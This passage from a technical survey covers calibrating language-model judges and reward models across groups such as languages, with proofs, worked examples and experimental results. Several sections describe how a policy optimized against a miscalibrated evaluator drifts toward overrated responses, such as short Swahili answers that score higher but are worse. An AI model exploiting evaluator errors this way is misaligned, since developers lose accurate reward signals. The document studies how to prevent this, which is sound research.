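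The rates alone aren't enough to calculate how many labels a real project would need. As a rough guide, estimating the share of good responses for one combination of language and score level to within 5 percentage points takes up to 385 labels (at 95% confidence). Twenty languages with ten score levels each make 200 combinations, which would take about 77,000 labels if the responses are spread evenly. Multiaccuracy over the same languages would take about 7,700.

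The other difficulty is computation. The basic algorithm checks every group, so its running time is proportional to their number. This is practical for twenty languages but not for the 3.9 million groups formed by combining any four of a hundred traits. A developer can instead train a model to predict the remaining errors from the inputs. If the model does slightly better than chance, the developer can use its predictions to decide which scores to correct. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration is essentially as hard as this learning problem, known as *weak agnostic learning*. For some collections of groups, standard cryptographic assumptions imply that no fast method exists.

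### What calibrated multiaccuracy adds

Multiaccuracy alone is weak. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) shows that even if one of the tests can predict good-or-bad labels with 75% accuracy, a predictor can pass every test and still be worthless, meaning that no rule based on its scores beats guessing. If a test is 90% accurate, calling a response good whenever a multiaccurate predictor scores it above 0.5 is guaranteed to be right only 80% of the time. If the predictor is also calibrated overall, the guarantee rises to 90%, so this rule does at least as well as the best test.

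This extra calibration is easy to get because standard software can fit a multiaccurate model and calibrate it, whereas multicalibration needs specialized code. But Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) explain in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* that calibration and multiaccuracy favor different numbers of distinct scores. Checking calibration requires many responses with the same score, so there should be few distinct scores, while multiaccuracy needs enough of them to follow the differences between inputs. Achieving both therefore takes more labels than achieving either one.

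Lu and colleagues ease this conflict by randomly rounding each score to one of two nearby values, with probabilities that keep its average unchanged. An evaluator using this method deliberately adds a little noise, redrawn each time it scores an input. Their method without random rounding avoids this noise, but running it directly can take exponential time.

An evaluator that satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy can still be wrong at a given score within a language, if the errors cancel when averaged across languages and across scores. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of long English, short English, long Swahili and short Swahili responses. In English, 90% of the long responses and 10% of the short ones are good, while in Swahili half of each are good. An evaluator that gives long responses 0.7 and short ones 0.3 is calibrated overall, and its average score is right in both languages. But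 among responses scored 0.7, 90% of the English ones are good, compared with 50% of the Swahili ones.

For many decisions this doesn't matter. *Omnipredictors* (2021) introduced the *omnipredictor*, a single predictor that serves users with different aims. One developer might show an answer if it is more likely right than wrong, while another, working on medical advice, might require a 95% chance that it is right. Each can apply their own rule to the same scores and do about as well as if they had picked the best rule for their purpose from a fixed collection. The original proof relied on multicalibration. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later version that needs only calibration and multiaccuracy. In Gibbs and Tibshirani's version, a user's shortfall is at most the sum of the multiaccuracy error and the calibration error. If each error is 0.01,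 no user's shortfall exceeds 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even calibrated multiaccuracy is more than necessary here, since other methods produce omnipredictors with about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ labels.

### When a new policy writes the responses

All these guarantees are averages over the data used for calibration, which would normally be responses from the policy before training. Training then changes the policy. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The new policy's average error is the old policy's average error with each response weighted by its ratio:

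$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,s - r^*\,] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\,\rho\,(s - r^*)\,]$$

The right-hand side has the same form as the definition of multiaccuracy, with $\rho$ in place of $g$. The definition also works for test functions that take values other than 0 and 1. So if $\rho$ is one of the test functions, the new policy's average score is within α of its average true reward, even though the developer has labelled none of its responses. If $\rho$ only resembles a test function $c$, the gap is at most

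$$\alpha + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|\rho - c|$$

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, proved a result of this kind for surveys, where the ratio compares two populations instead of two policies. They had to assume that people with the same characteristics have the same outcomes in both populations. The corresponding assumption for evaluators is safer, because the quality of a given response doesn't depend on which policy wrote it.

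One test of the method used two US health surveys with different mixes of people. A random forest, a standard prediction method, learned to predict death within 15 years from one survey and then estimated the death rate in the other, where the actual rate was 17.6%. Using the first survey's own death rate as the estimate gave a figure 10.1 points too high. The random forest was off by 1.1 points, and correcting it for multiaccuracy reduced the error to 0.5. For people aged 18 to 24, the correction reduced the error from 6.0 points to 1.8, but for those aged 75 and over it increased the error from 0.5 to 2.2.

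The choice of test functions matters more when the shift is large. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues exaggerated the differences between two surveys about voting. Corrections based on linear regression kept the error low, while those based on decision trees left little error when the shift followed a decision tree but considerable error when it followed a logistic formula.

If Swahili prompts rise from half of the traffic to 90%, the reversed evaluator in the table gives an average score of 0.34, which matches the 34% of responses that are good. Multiaccuracy over languages guarantees this match because the ratio depends only on the language. But a policy trained on these scores would learn to write short Swahili responses, because they score higher. On Swahili prompts, the average score would rise to 0.5 while the share of good responses fell to 10%. Multiaccuracy over languages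 does not prevent this error, because the ratio now also depends on length and none of the test functions do.

Under a KL penalty, the best policy's ratio is $e^{s/\beta}/Z(x)$, which depends on the score. Multicalibration is therefore more useful than multiaccuracy, because it limits the error at each score level. If $Z$ is the same for all prompts in a region, the gap between score and true reward there is at most α times the largest ratio. With scores between 0 and 1, that ratio is at most $e^{1/\beta}$. For α = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.07 when β = 0.5, but the bound rises to 1.5 when β = 0.2, which is uninformative on a scale from 0 to 1. In best-of-N the largest ratio is N, so with the same α the bound for N = 64 is 0.64. These are worst cases, but they show that a small calibration error guarantees a small gap only under mild optimization.

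Strong optimization also produces responses that may be unlike any in the calibration data. In the earlier example with a KL weight of 0.25, the typical response after training was overrated to a degree that only about one in 32,000 responses reached before training. Ten thousand labelled responses from the old policy would probably include none that overrated. Labelling some of the new policy's responses and repeating the correction would help.

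### Why calibrated scores remove the optimizer's curse

Best-of-N normally picks a response whose score is too high. Suppose, though, that the scores are calibrated within each region, so that candidate $i$ has

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r^*_i \mid s_i, g_i\,] = s_i$$

and suppose that the candidates are independent of one another.

1. Fix the scores and regions of all the candidates. This settles which one wins.
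2. The other candidates' scores carry no information about the winner's true reward, because the candidates are independent. Its expected true reward therefore depends only on its own score and region, and calibration makes it equal to the score.
3. This is true for every possible set of scores, so on average the winner's true reward equals its score.

The winner's true reward may still be lower or higher than its score, but these errors average to zero. In the earlier example with eight quiet and eight noisy candidates, calibrating the raw scores would turn them into the shrunken scores, so the winner's average score would match its average true reward of 1.31.

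Unlike the shrinkage formula, calibration doesn't require knowing σ or the spread of true rewards. The developer groups labelled responses by region and raw score and finds that those scoring 3 in the noisy region have an average true reward of 0.6. Calibration also works when the errors aren't bell-shaped, or when bad answers have noisier scores than good ones. In the earlier example of noisier wrong answers, calibration would turn a raw score of 2 into 0.67 and a raw score of 5 into 0.015, so best-of-N would choose correctly between them. The developer would need a lot of labels to estimate the value for a raw score of 5, because only one response in 320 scores 5 or more.

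Calibration over the data as a whole isn't enough if all the candidates come from one region, as they do when the prompt is in Swahili. The language-blind evaluator would pick a Swahili response with a score of 0.7, but such a response would be good only half the time.

The independence assumption is a bigger problem, since the candidates all answer the same prompt. Suppose a model always gets half of the prompts right and the other half wrong. On the prompts it can answer, 90% of its responses score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1. On the others, 10% score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1. The scores are perfectly calibrated, because 90% of the responses scoring 0.9 are right and 10% of those scoring 0.1 are. But on a prompt the model can't answer, there is about an 81% chance that at least one of 16 responses scores 0.9. The responses that best-of-16 selects have an average score of 0.83, but only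 half of them are right.

Real evaluators probably fall between this case and full independence, since Xin found that a verifier's errors on answers to the same prompt were partly correlated.

One remedy is to calibrate on the winners. In the example, 55% of the winners that score 0.9 are right, so a developer who labelled a sample of winners would lower 0.9 to 0.55. This corrects the estimate of how good the winners are but not the choice of winner, and a different N would need a different correction. Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, study a general version of this idea. Their predictors take a person and a possible decision, such as an extra class for a struggling student, much as an evaluator takes a prompt and a response. Kim and Perdomo require the predicted and actual results to agree, on average, for the decisions that the predictor would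 recommend. They prove that a predictor can learn this from data in which the decisions were made at random. But the amount of data needed grows with the number of possible decisions, and a language model has far more possible responses than a school has decisions to choose from.

### The noise that remains

Calibration makes noisy scores less extreme without making them more informative. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, show that the scores of a multicalibrated predictor can't be more spread out than the true values. Within any group, calibration at every score level gives $\mathbb{E}[g\,s\,r^*] = \mathbb{E}[g\,s^2]$, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

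$$\mathbb{E}[\,g\,s^2\,] \le \mathbb{E}[\,g\,{r^*}^2\,]$$

Multiaccuracy has no such effect, so a multiaccurate evaluator can be overconfident. Gopalan and colleagues also show that the effect doesn't require full multicalibration. The errors in each group only need to average zero, both as they are and after each is multiplied by its score, which is easier to achieve.

For example, in a region where true rewards have a variance of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 (the scores needn't lie between 0 and 1 here), calibration reduces the variance of the scores from 5 to 0.2. The typical error falls from 2 to 0.89. But calibration doesn't change the order of the scores within the region, so the evaluator still ranks only 64% of pairs correctly when their true rewards are one point apart, and improving that requires a better evaluator.

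Errors that don't correlate with any of the groups also remain. If the groups are languages, a Swahili response with a confident tone can still get the same score as a better Swahili response with a plain tone. A developer can add groups based on tone, but only after thinking of tone or finding it with a model trained to predict the remaining errors.

The guarantees also don't correct for bias in the labels. If annotators overrate long answers by 0.1, a multicalibrated evaluator will too, even if long answers are one of its groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say their method doesn't address unfairness in the data.

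### Calibrating the variance

The cautious rules for selection and training need an estimate of the noise as well as a good average score. *Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2020) extends multicalibration to predictions of variance.

Even a perfect variance predictor can fail the obvious calibration test, which requires the labels of all responses with a predicted variance of $v$ to have a variance of $v$. Suppose that half of the responses always get a label of 0 and the other half always get 1. A perfect predictor assigns each response a variance of zero, but the labels of all the responses together have a variance of 0.25.

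Jung and colleagues fix this by comparing only responses with the same predicted mean. In every group, the responses with a predicted mean of $m$ and a predicted variance of $v$ must have marks whose mean is about $m$ and whose variance is about $v$. Their algorithm alternates between two corrections:

1. Calibrate the predicted means.
2. For each labelled response, calculate the squared difference between its mark and its predicted mean. Treat these squares as labels and calibrate the predicted variances to them.
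3. The new variances divide the responses into new sets. Check the means in each of these and correct any that are wrong.
4. Correcting the means changes the squared differences, so return to step 2. Stop when neither the means nor the variances need correcting.

Jung and colleagues prove that this procedure ends after a limited number of rounds and that the number of labels it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

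The result also gives ranges that are valid in every group. By Chebyshev's inequality, among responses in a group with the same predicted mean and variance $v$, at least 90% of marks lie within $\sqrt{v/0.1}$ of the predicted mean. This guarantee does not apply to each response separately. The ranges are also wide. If marks run from 0 to 1 and the predicted standard deviation is 0.2, the range extends 0.63 either side of the mean, compared with 0.33 for a bell curve. Calibrating the fourth moment as well would reduce this to about 0.47 if the marks were roughly bell-shaped.

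Moment multicalibration adds nothing when labels only mark responses as right or wrong, because the mean then determines the variance. If 60% of a set of responses are right, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, whatever the reason for the split. Moment multicalibration is more useful for graded marks, such as essay scores. If inputs in one language are less informative about quality than inputs in another, the predicted variances for the first language will be higher, which gives a developer a direct measure of uneven reliability.

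That measure is still an average. Suppose that half of the Swahili essays with a predicted mark of 0.6 have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other half have one of 0.4. If no group separates the two halves, a single predicted standard deviation of 0.29 for all of them would pass every test. A rule that subtracts a multiple of that prediction would then penalize the noisier half too little and the other half too much.

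## Do judges and reward models improve when calibrated group by group?

Calibrating a judge group by group makes its stated confidence much more accurate when human labels are plentiful. Whether the judge also picks the better answer more often seems to depend on what other information the correction can use. The best evidence is about biases towards an answer's position, length or source, and there is much less evidence about subjects and languages.

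### Correcting a judge without listing its biases

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) introduces CaLLM, which corrects a judge that compares two answers. It doesn't retrain the judge, and it works like this:

1. The judge reads both answers once and states how likely people are to prefer the first.
2. A language model turns each answer into an embedding. CaLLM subtracts one embedding from the other and compresses the difference into 4 to 32 numbers.
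3. MCGrad, a multicalibration program, receives these numbers and the judge's stated confidence. It uses decision trees, fitted to human choices, to find sets of comparisons where the confidence is wrong, and corrects it there.

The developer doesn't have to list any groups, so a bias that nobody has thought of can still be corrected. How well this works depends on what the inputs reveal. Suppose MCGrad removes every error that its inputs make visible. Among comparisons with similar confidence, the average error left in a group is then at most

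$$\frac{\lambda\,\varphi}{p}$$

Here λ is the typical size of the judge's errors that the inputs don't reveal. The second factor, φ, measures how much the inputs leave unknown about which comparisons belong to the group, and $p$ is the group's share of the comparisons. Since λ and φ multiply, bias can survive only where the inputs miss both the group and the judge's error. (The full bound adds terms for visible errors that MCGrad fails to remove.)

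For example, suppose a judge always gives a 50% probability that people prefer the first answer, but people choose it 70% of the time in one half of the comparisons and 30% in the other. If the inputs carry no information, λ is 0.2, φ is 0.5 and $p$ is 0.5, so the bound is 0.2, which equals the judge's error in each half. If the inputs revealed which half a comparison came from, the bound would be zero.

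Small groups get much less protection. If a language makes up 2% of the comparisons and can't be identified from the inputs, hidden errors with a typical size of only 0.05 overall could still mean an error of 35 percentage points in that language. CaLLM's inputs may well lack this information, because two answers to the same prompt usually share a language and a subject, and subtracting their embeddings removes much of what they have in common. A developer can fix this by adding the language as an extra input, which makes φ zero.

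### Results on five datasets

The researchers used Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model, both to judge and to produce the embeddings. They fitted the correction on four fifths of each dataset and tested it on the rest, keeping all comparisons for a prompt on the same side of the split. The table shows the calibration error in the worst-affected group before and after correction. The error is a relative measure, so 15% doesn't mean the confidence is wrong by 15 percentage points.

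| Dataset | Comparisons | Position error | Length error | Model-family error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU (safety prompts) | 73,900 | 12.3% → 2.8% | 22.5% → 5.6% | – | 63% → 69% |
| Chatbot Arena conversations | 53,800 | 16.1% → 3.7% | 16.2% → 4.5% | 16.1% → 2.6% | 63% → 68% |
| PPE (human preferences) | 10,200 | 15.0% → 5.4% | 16.1% → 7.5% | 15.0% → 4.8% | 64% → 67% |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 7.4% → 6.9% | 13.1% → 5.2% | 6.8% → 5.2% | 86% → 93% |
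| MT-Bench | 709 | 15.9% → 13.4% | 16.2% → 13.5% | 12.0% → 11.9% | 79% → 81% |

CaLLM reduced error by a median of about 64% for position bias, 60% for length bias and 46% for model-family bias. Four existing remedies achieved at most 36%, 22% and 31%. One averages the judge's confidence over both orders of the answers, another interleaves the answers in a single prompt, and the other two adjust the judge's confidence for position or for length. CaLLM had the lowest error in 11 of the 14 combinations of dataset and bias, and in 10 of 12 in a repeat test with Qwen 2.5 7B as the judge.

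The three exceptions were all on the two smallest datasets. MT-Bench is too small to show much either way. Each test fold has only about 140 comparisons, so even a perfectly calibrated judge would show an error of roughly 10% by chance.

Adding position, length and family as explicit inputs helped most with length, where the error fell from 5.6% to 2.8% on the PKU data and from 7.5% to 4.0% on PPE. It also removed the last strong statistical evidence of miscalibration, which had remained for length on the two largest datasets. The family error hardly changed, probably because in about 98% of cases the embeddings already revealed whether an answer came from the judge's own family.

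As the formula predicts, recognizing the group isn't always necessary. On the PKU data, the inputs predicted the position group no better than a coin toss, yet the position error fell by 77%.

### Where the gains come from

Part of the improvement comes from fixing a fault that affects every group. On both the Arena and PPE data, the uncorrected judge's position and family errors are identical to two decimal places, probably because both mostly reflect the same general miscalibration.

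*Platt scaling* can correct much of this. It adjusts all of a judge's probabilities with a single formula, whose two parameters stretch and shift them:

$$\text{new log-odds} = a \times \text{old log-odds} + b$$

The researchers tried it on the same judge, along with two other multicalibration methods that grouped similar comparisons into clusters. Log loss is the average of $-\ln(\text{probability given to the answer people chose})$, so lower is better. These are averages over the five datasets:

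| Correction | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.62 |
| Platt scaling | 72.4% | 0.53 |
| Cluster-based multicalibration (either method) | 72.4–72.6% | 0.52 |
| CaLLM | 75.6% | 0.48 |

Platt scaling alone provides about two thirds of the improvement in log loss, but only 1.4 of the 4.6 points gained in accuracy. The cluster-based methods add almost nothing to that. CaLLM's further gain in accuracy therefore probably comes from the embeddings, which let MCGrad learn what people prefer much as a reward model does. The comparison doesn't include a plain classifier trained on the same embeddings, confidences and labels, which would show how much multicalibration adds.

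The benefit for calibration is clearer. CaLLM had a lower group error than Platt scaling in all 14 combinations, and its length error was at least 27% lower than that of the best alternative calibration method.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* also proves when calibration will improve a judge's accuracy. Calibration can change accuracy only in comparisons where it reverses the judge's choice. If the corrected confidence is perfectly calibrated, both where the judge originally chose the first answer and where it chose the second, any set of reversals raises accuracy on average. For example, reversing 10% of the choices, with an average confidence of 60% in the new choices, would raise accuracy by 10% × (60% − 40%), or 2 percentage points.

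### What the correction does for noise

CaLLM targets bias within groups. Like any calibration, it makes noisy scores less extreme without making them more informative. If a judge's confidence is 90% on Swahili inputs but it is right only 65% of the time, calibrating by language lowers its confidence to 65% and leaves its error rate at 35%.

A calibrated confidence of 65% is still useful, because a developer can send uncertain comparisons to human reviewers or give them less weight in training. If the developer uses the confidence as the reward, calibration shrinks the gap between the two answers' rewards from 0.8 to 0.3, so the policy learns less from each noisy comparison. GRPO would undo this if every gap within a prompt shrank by the same factor, because it divides by the group standard deviation.

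CaLLM can reduce noise that is predictable from the embeddings. If the embeddings capture an answer's tone, for example, MCGrad can correct a judge that overrates confident Swahili answers, even if nobody has listed tone as a group. CaLLM can't remove noise that varies between calls to the judge, because it uses only a single judgement.

### A calibrated probability as the training reward

A correction that works on a fixed dataset may fail once a policy trains against it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* tests this for a single correction applied to every input. The researchers used a 27-billion-parameter judge built by their own company, FuturixAI. The judge reads a mathematics problem and an answer, and returns the probability that the final answer is correct. They averaged this probability over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then applied Platt scaling fitted to 1,024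 labelled answers from four other models. They used the result as the reward and kept the correction fixed during training.

The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps on 5,584 problems. The researchers used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the probabilities mattered. They compared the reward with the answer key, random rewards and an ordinary judge. The ordinary judge used the same base model and calibration procedure, but took its probability from how likely the model was to write each option's letter. The last column gives the calibration error on the policy's own answers during training:

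| Reward | Accuracy on 500 test problems | Calibration error during training |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2% | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Ordinary judge, calibrated | 75.5% | 14.1 points |
| FuturixAI judge, calibrated | 76.8% | 7.4 points |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – |

The calibrated reward worked about as well as the answer key, without access to the answers. But no run used the same judge without calibration, so the results don't show that calibration caused the gain. Calibration may have contributed little, because the fitted formula mostly shifted the judge's log-odds down and barely stretched them. The difference between the two judges' policies could also be due to chance.

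The researchers didn't break down calibration during training by group. They did check the judge by subject beforehand, on 1,024 answers from other models in each subject:

| Subject | Error, uncorrected | Error, mathematics correction | Error, 100 labels from the subject | Correct when the judge gives over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.4 points | 4.8 | – | 87% |
| General knowledge | 9.6 | 7.4 | – | 94% |
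| Instruction following | 8.6 | 7.5 | – | 91% |
| Graduate-level science | 11.8 | 8.8 | 7.5 | 76% |
| Short Python programs | 16.2 | 14.2 | 9.0 | 74% |

(The last column uses the judge's uncorrected probabilities. Even a perfectly calibrated judge would show an error of two or three points in samples this small.)

A correction fitted on mathematics helped in every subject, but least in code, where 100 labels from code itself helped much more. The researchers suggest that a judge reading a program without running it can't tell which unusual inputs will break it. For the ordinary judge, by contrast, a correction fitted on mathematics raised the error in all four other subjects, for example from 19.9 to 30.0 points in instruction following.

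The judge's calibration also varied with problem difficulty. In a second set of runs, the policy trained only on 1,758 problems that it had mostly failed before training. The corrected judge gave the policy's answers an average probability of 28% of being correct, but only 17% were. On the full training set, the same correction had made the judge's probabilities 4 to 6 points too low. The correction was based on answers of mixed difficulty, so it couldn't suit both sets.

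The overconfidence may have slowed learning. The reward in that run, which also gave partial credit for correct steps, averaged 0.73 for right answers and 0.41 for wrong ones, where an answer key would have given 1 and 0. The policy reached 74.1% on the test problems, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the answer key, though this difference could be chance. The researchers propose recalibrating on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems, which would amount to calibrating by difficulty, but they haven't tested it.

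### Keeping the weak judges

Developers with several judges often keep the most accurate ones and drop the rest. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) argues that this wastes information when there are labels for calibration. Suppose one judge is right 80% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. If the best judge prefers answer A and the other two prefer B, A is still more likely to be better, but the weaker judges' votes lower that probability from 80% to 64%.

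Even a judge that is usually wrong can help. For independent judges, the best way to combine votes gives a judge with accuracy $a$ a weight of

$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

A judge with 70% accuracy gets a weight of 0.85, and one with 30% accuracy gets −0.85, which reverses its vote. Only a judge that is right half the time gets zero weight. Li proves that if each judge's reliability is known, adding a judge cannot worsen the best achievable log loss.

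The argument is even stronger when accuracy varies by group. In Son and colleagues' safety test, Prometheus was right 89% of the time in English and 35% in Swahili. With equal numbers of comparisons in each language, its overall accuracy would be 62%, giving it a weight of 0.49 in both. Separate weights would be 2.09 in English and −0.62 in Swahili, so in Swahili its vote for an answer would count against that answer. The Swahili figure comes from about 90 pairs in which the right answer was always a refusal, so a developer would need to remeasure it before relying on it for other prompts.

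In practice, the weights come from limited data. With 50 labelled comparisons in a language, the estimated accuracy of a judge that is right 70% of the time has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. A panel of 38 judges in 20 languages needs 760 such estimates, and some will be far off. The same 50 comparisons per language can be used to evaluate every judge, so a larger panel doesn't need more labels.

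Li also compared full panels of 38 to 174 evaluators with the most accurate three, five or ten. After calibration, the full panel had a lower log loss in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the results look implausibly good. On JudgeBench, the calibrated panel's log loss was 0.016, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 98% every time, although the panel was right only 74% of the time before calibration. The data may have marked the right answer in a way that the calibration step could learn, though this is only a guess. Given this doubt about the experiment, the proof is better support for keeping weak judges.

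### Checking a correction on a new policy

Recalibrating for every new policy would be expensive, so it helps to know when an old correction still works. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a way to test this with only a small labelled sample. They used a cheap judge to score answers from five policies to 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, and treated GPT-5's scores as the true reward. They then used a small share of the answers to fit a curve that predicts GPT-5's scores from the judge's. The curve could also take an answer's length into account, which corrects a bias towards long answers.

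With GPT-5 labels for 5% of the data, the corrected scores ranked 99% of policy pairs correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of using GPT-5 throughout. The corrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true average about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the raw judge scores missed it in all 50 repeats. Because the labels came from GPT-5, these results show agreement with a stronger judge, not with people.

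To test the correction on another policy, Landesberg and Narayan labeled a few of its answers and checked whether the average difference between label and corrected score was zero. Three policies passed, but a deliberately unhelpful one failed because its corrected scores were 0.31 too high on average.

As they point out, a policy can pass this test and still be misjudged in some groups, because errors in different groups can cancel out. Running the test separately in each language would reveal errors that cancel out between languages. If the differences within a language have a standard deviation of 0.2, about 125 labels per language give an 80% chance of detecting an average error of 0.05.

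### An experiment on group calibration during training

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* measures whether a reward stays calibrated on a policy's own answers as training changes them, which it says nobody had done before. It pools its mathematics problems, so its results don't show whether a correction fitted separately to each group would stay accurate in each one. CaLLM's tests don't show this either, because they use fixed sets of comparisons and don't train a policy on the corrected judge.

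Mathematics problems translated into several languages would suit an experiment, because a program can check every answer. A researcher could train the same policy several times with only the reward changed:

| Reward | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Judge's raw probability | What happens without calibration |
| One correction for all languages | Whether a shared correction is enough |
| A separate correction for each language | Whether calibrating by group helps |
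| Multicalibration over language, length and difficulty | Whether finer groups hold up better |
| Multicalibration, refitted every 25 steps on new answers | Whether fresh labels restore calibration |
| Answer key, and random rewards | The best and worst results to expect |

Before training, the researcher would measure the bias and noise in each language. During training, they would mainly measure the gap between average reward and actual accuracy in each language. With 256 answers per step split across five languages, 20 steps would provide about 1,000 answers per language. If the errors were as large and as correlated as in the studies above, that would be enough to measure each gap to within about 4 points.

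If the group correction worked, the gap between reward and accuracy would stay near zero in every language. If the policy instead shifts toward overrated styles that none of the groups capture, reward will rise above accuracy. The theory predicts that this will happen most in languages where fixed errors vary most between styles. Comparing each language's gap with the noise measured beforehand would test that prediction.
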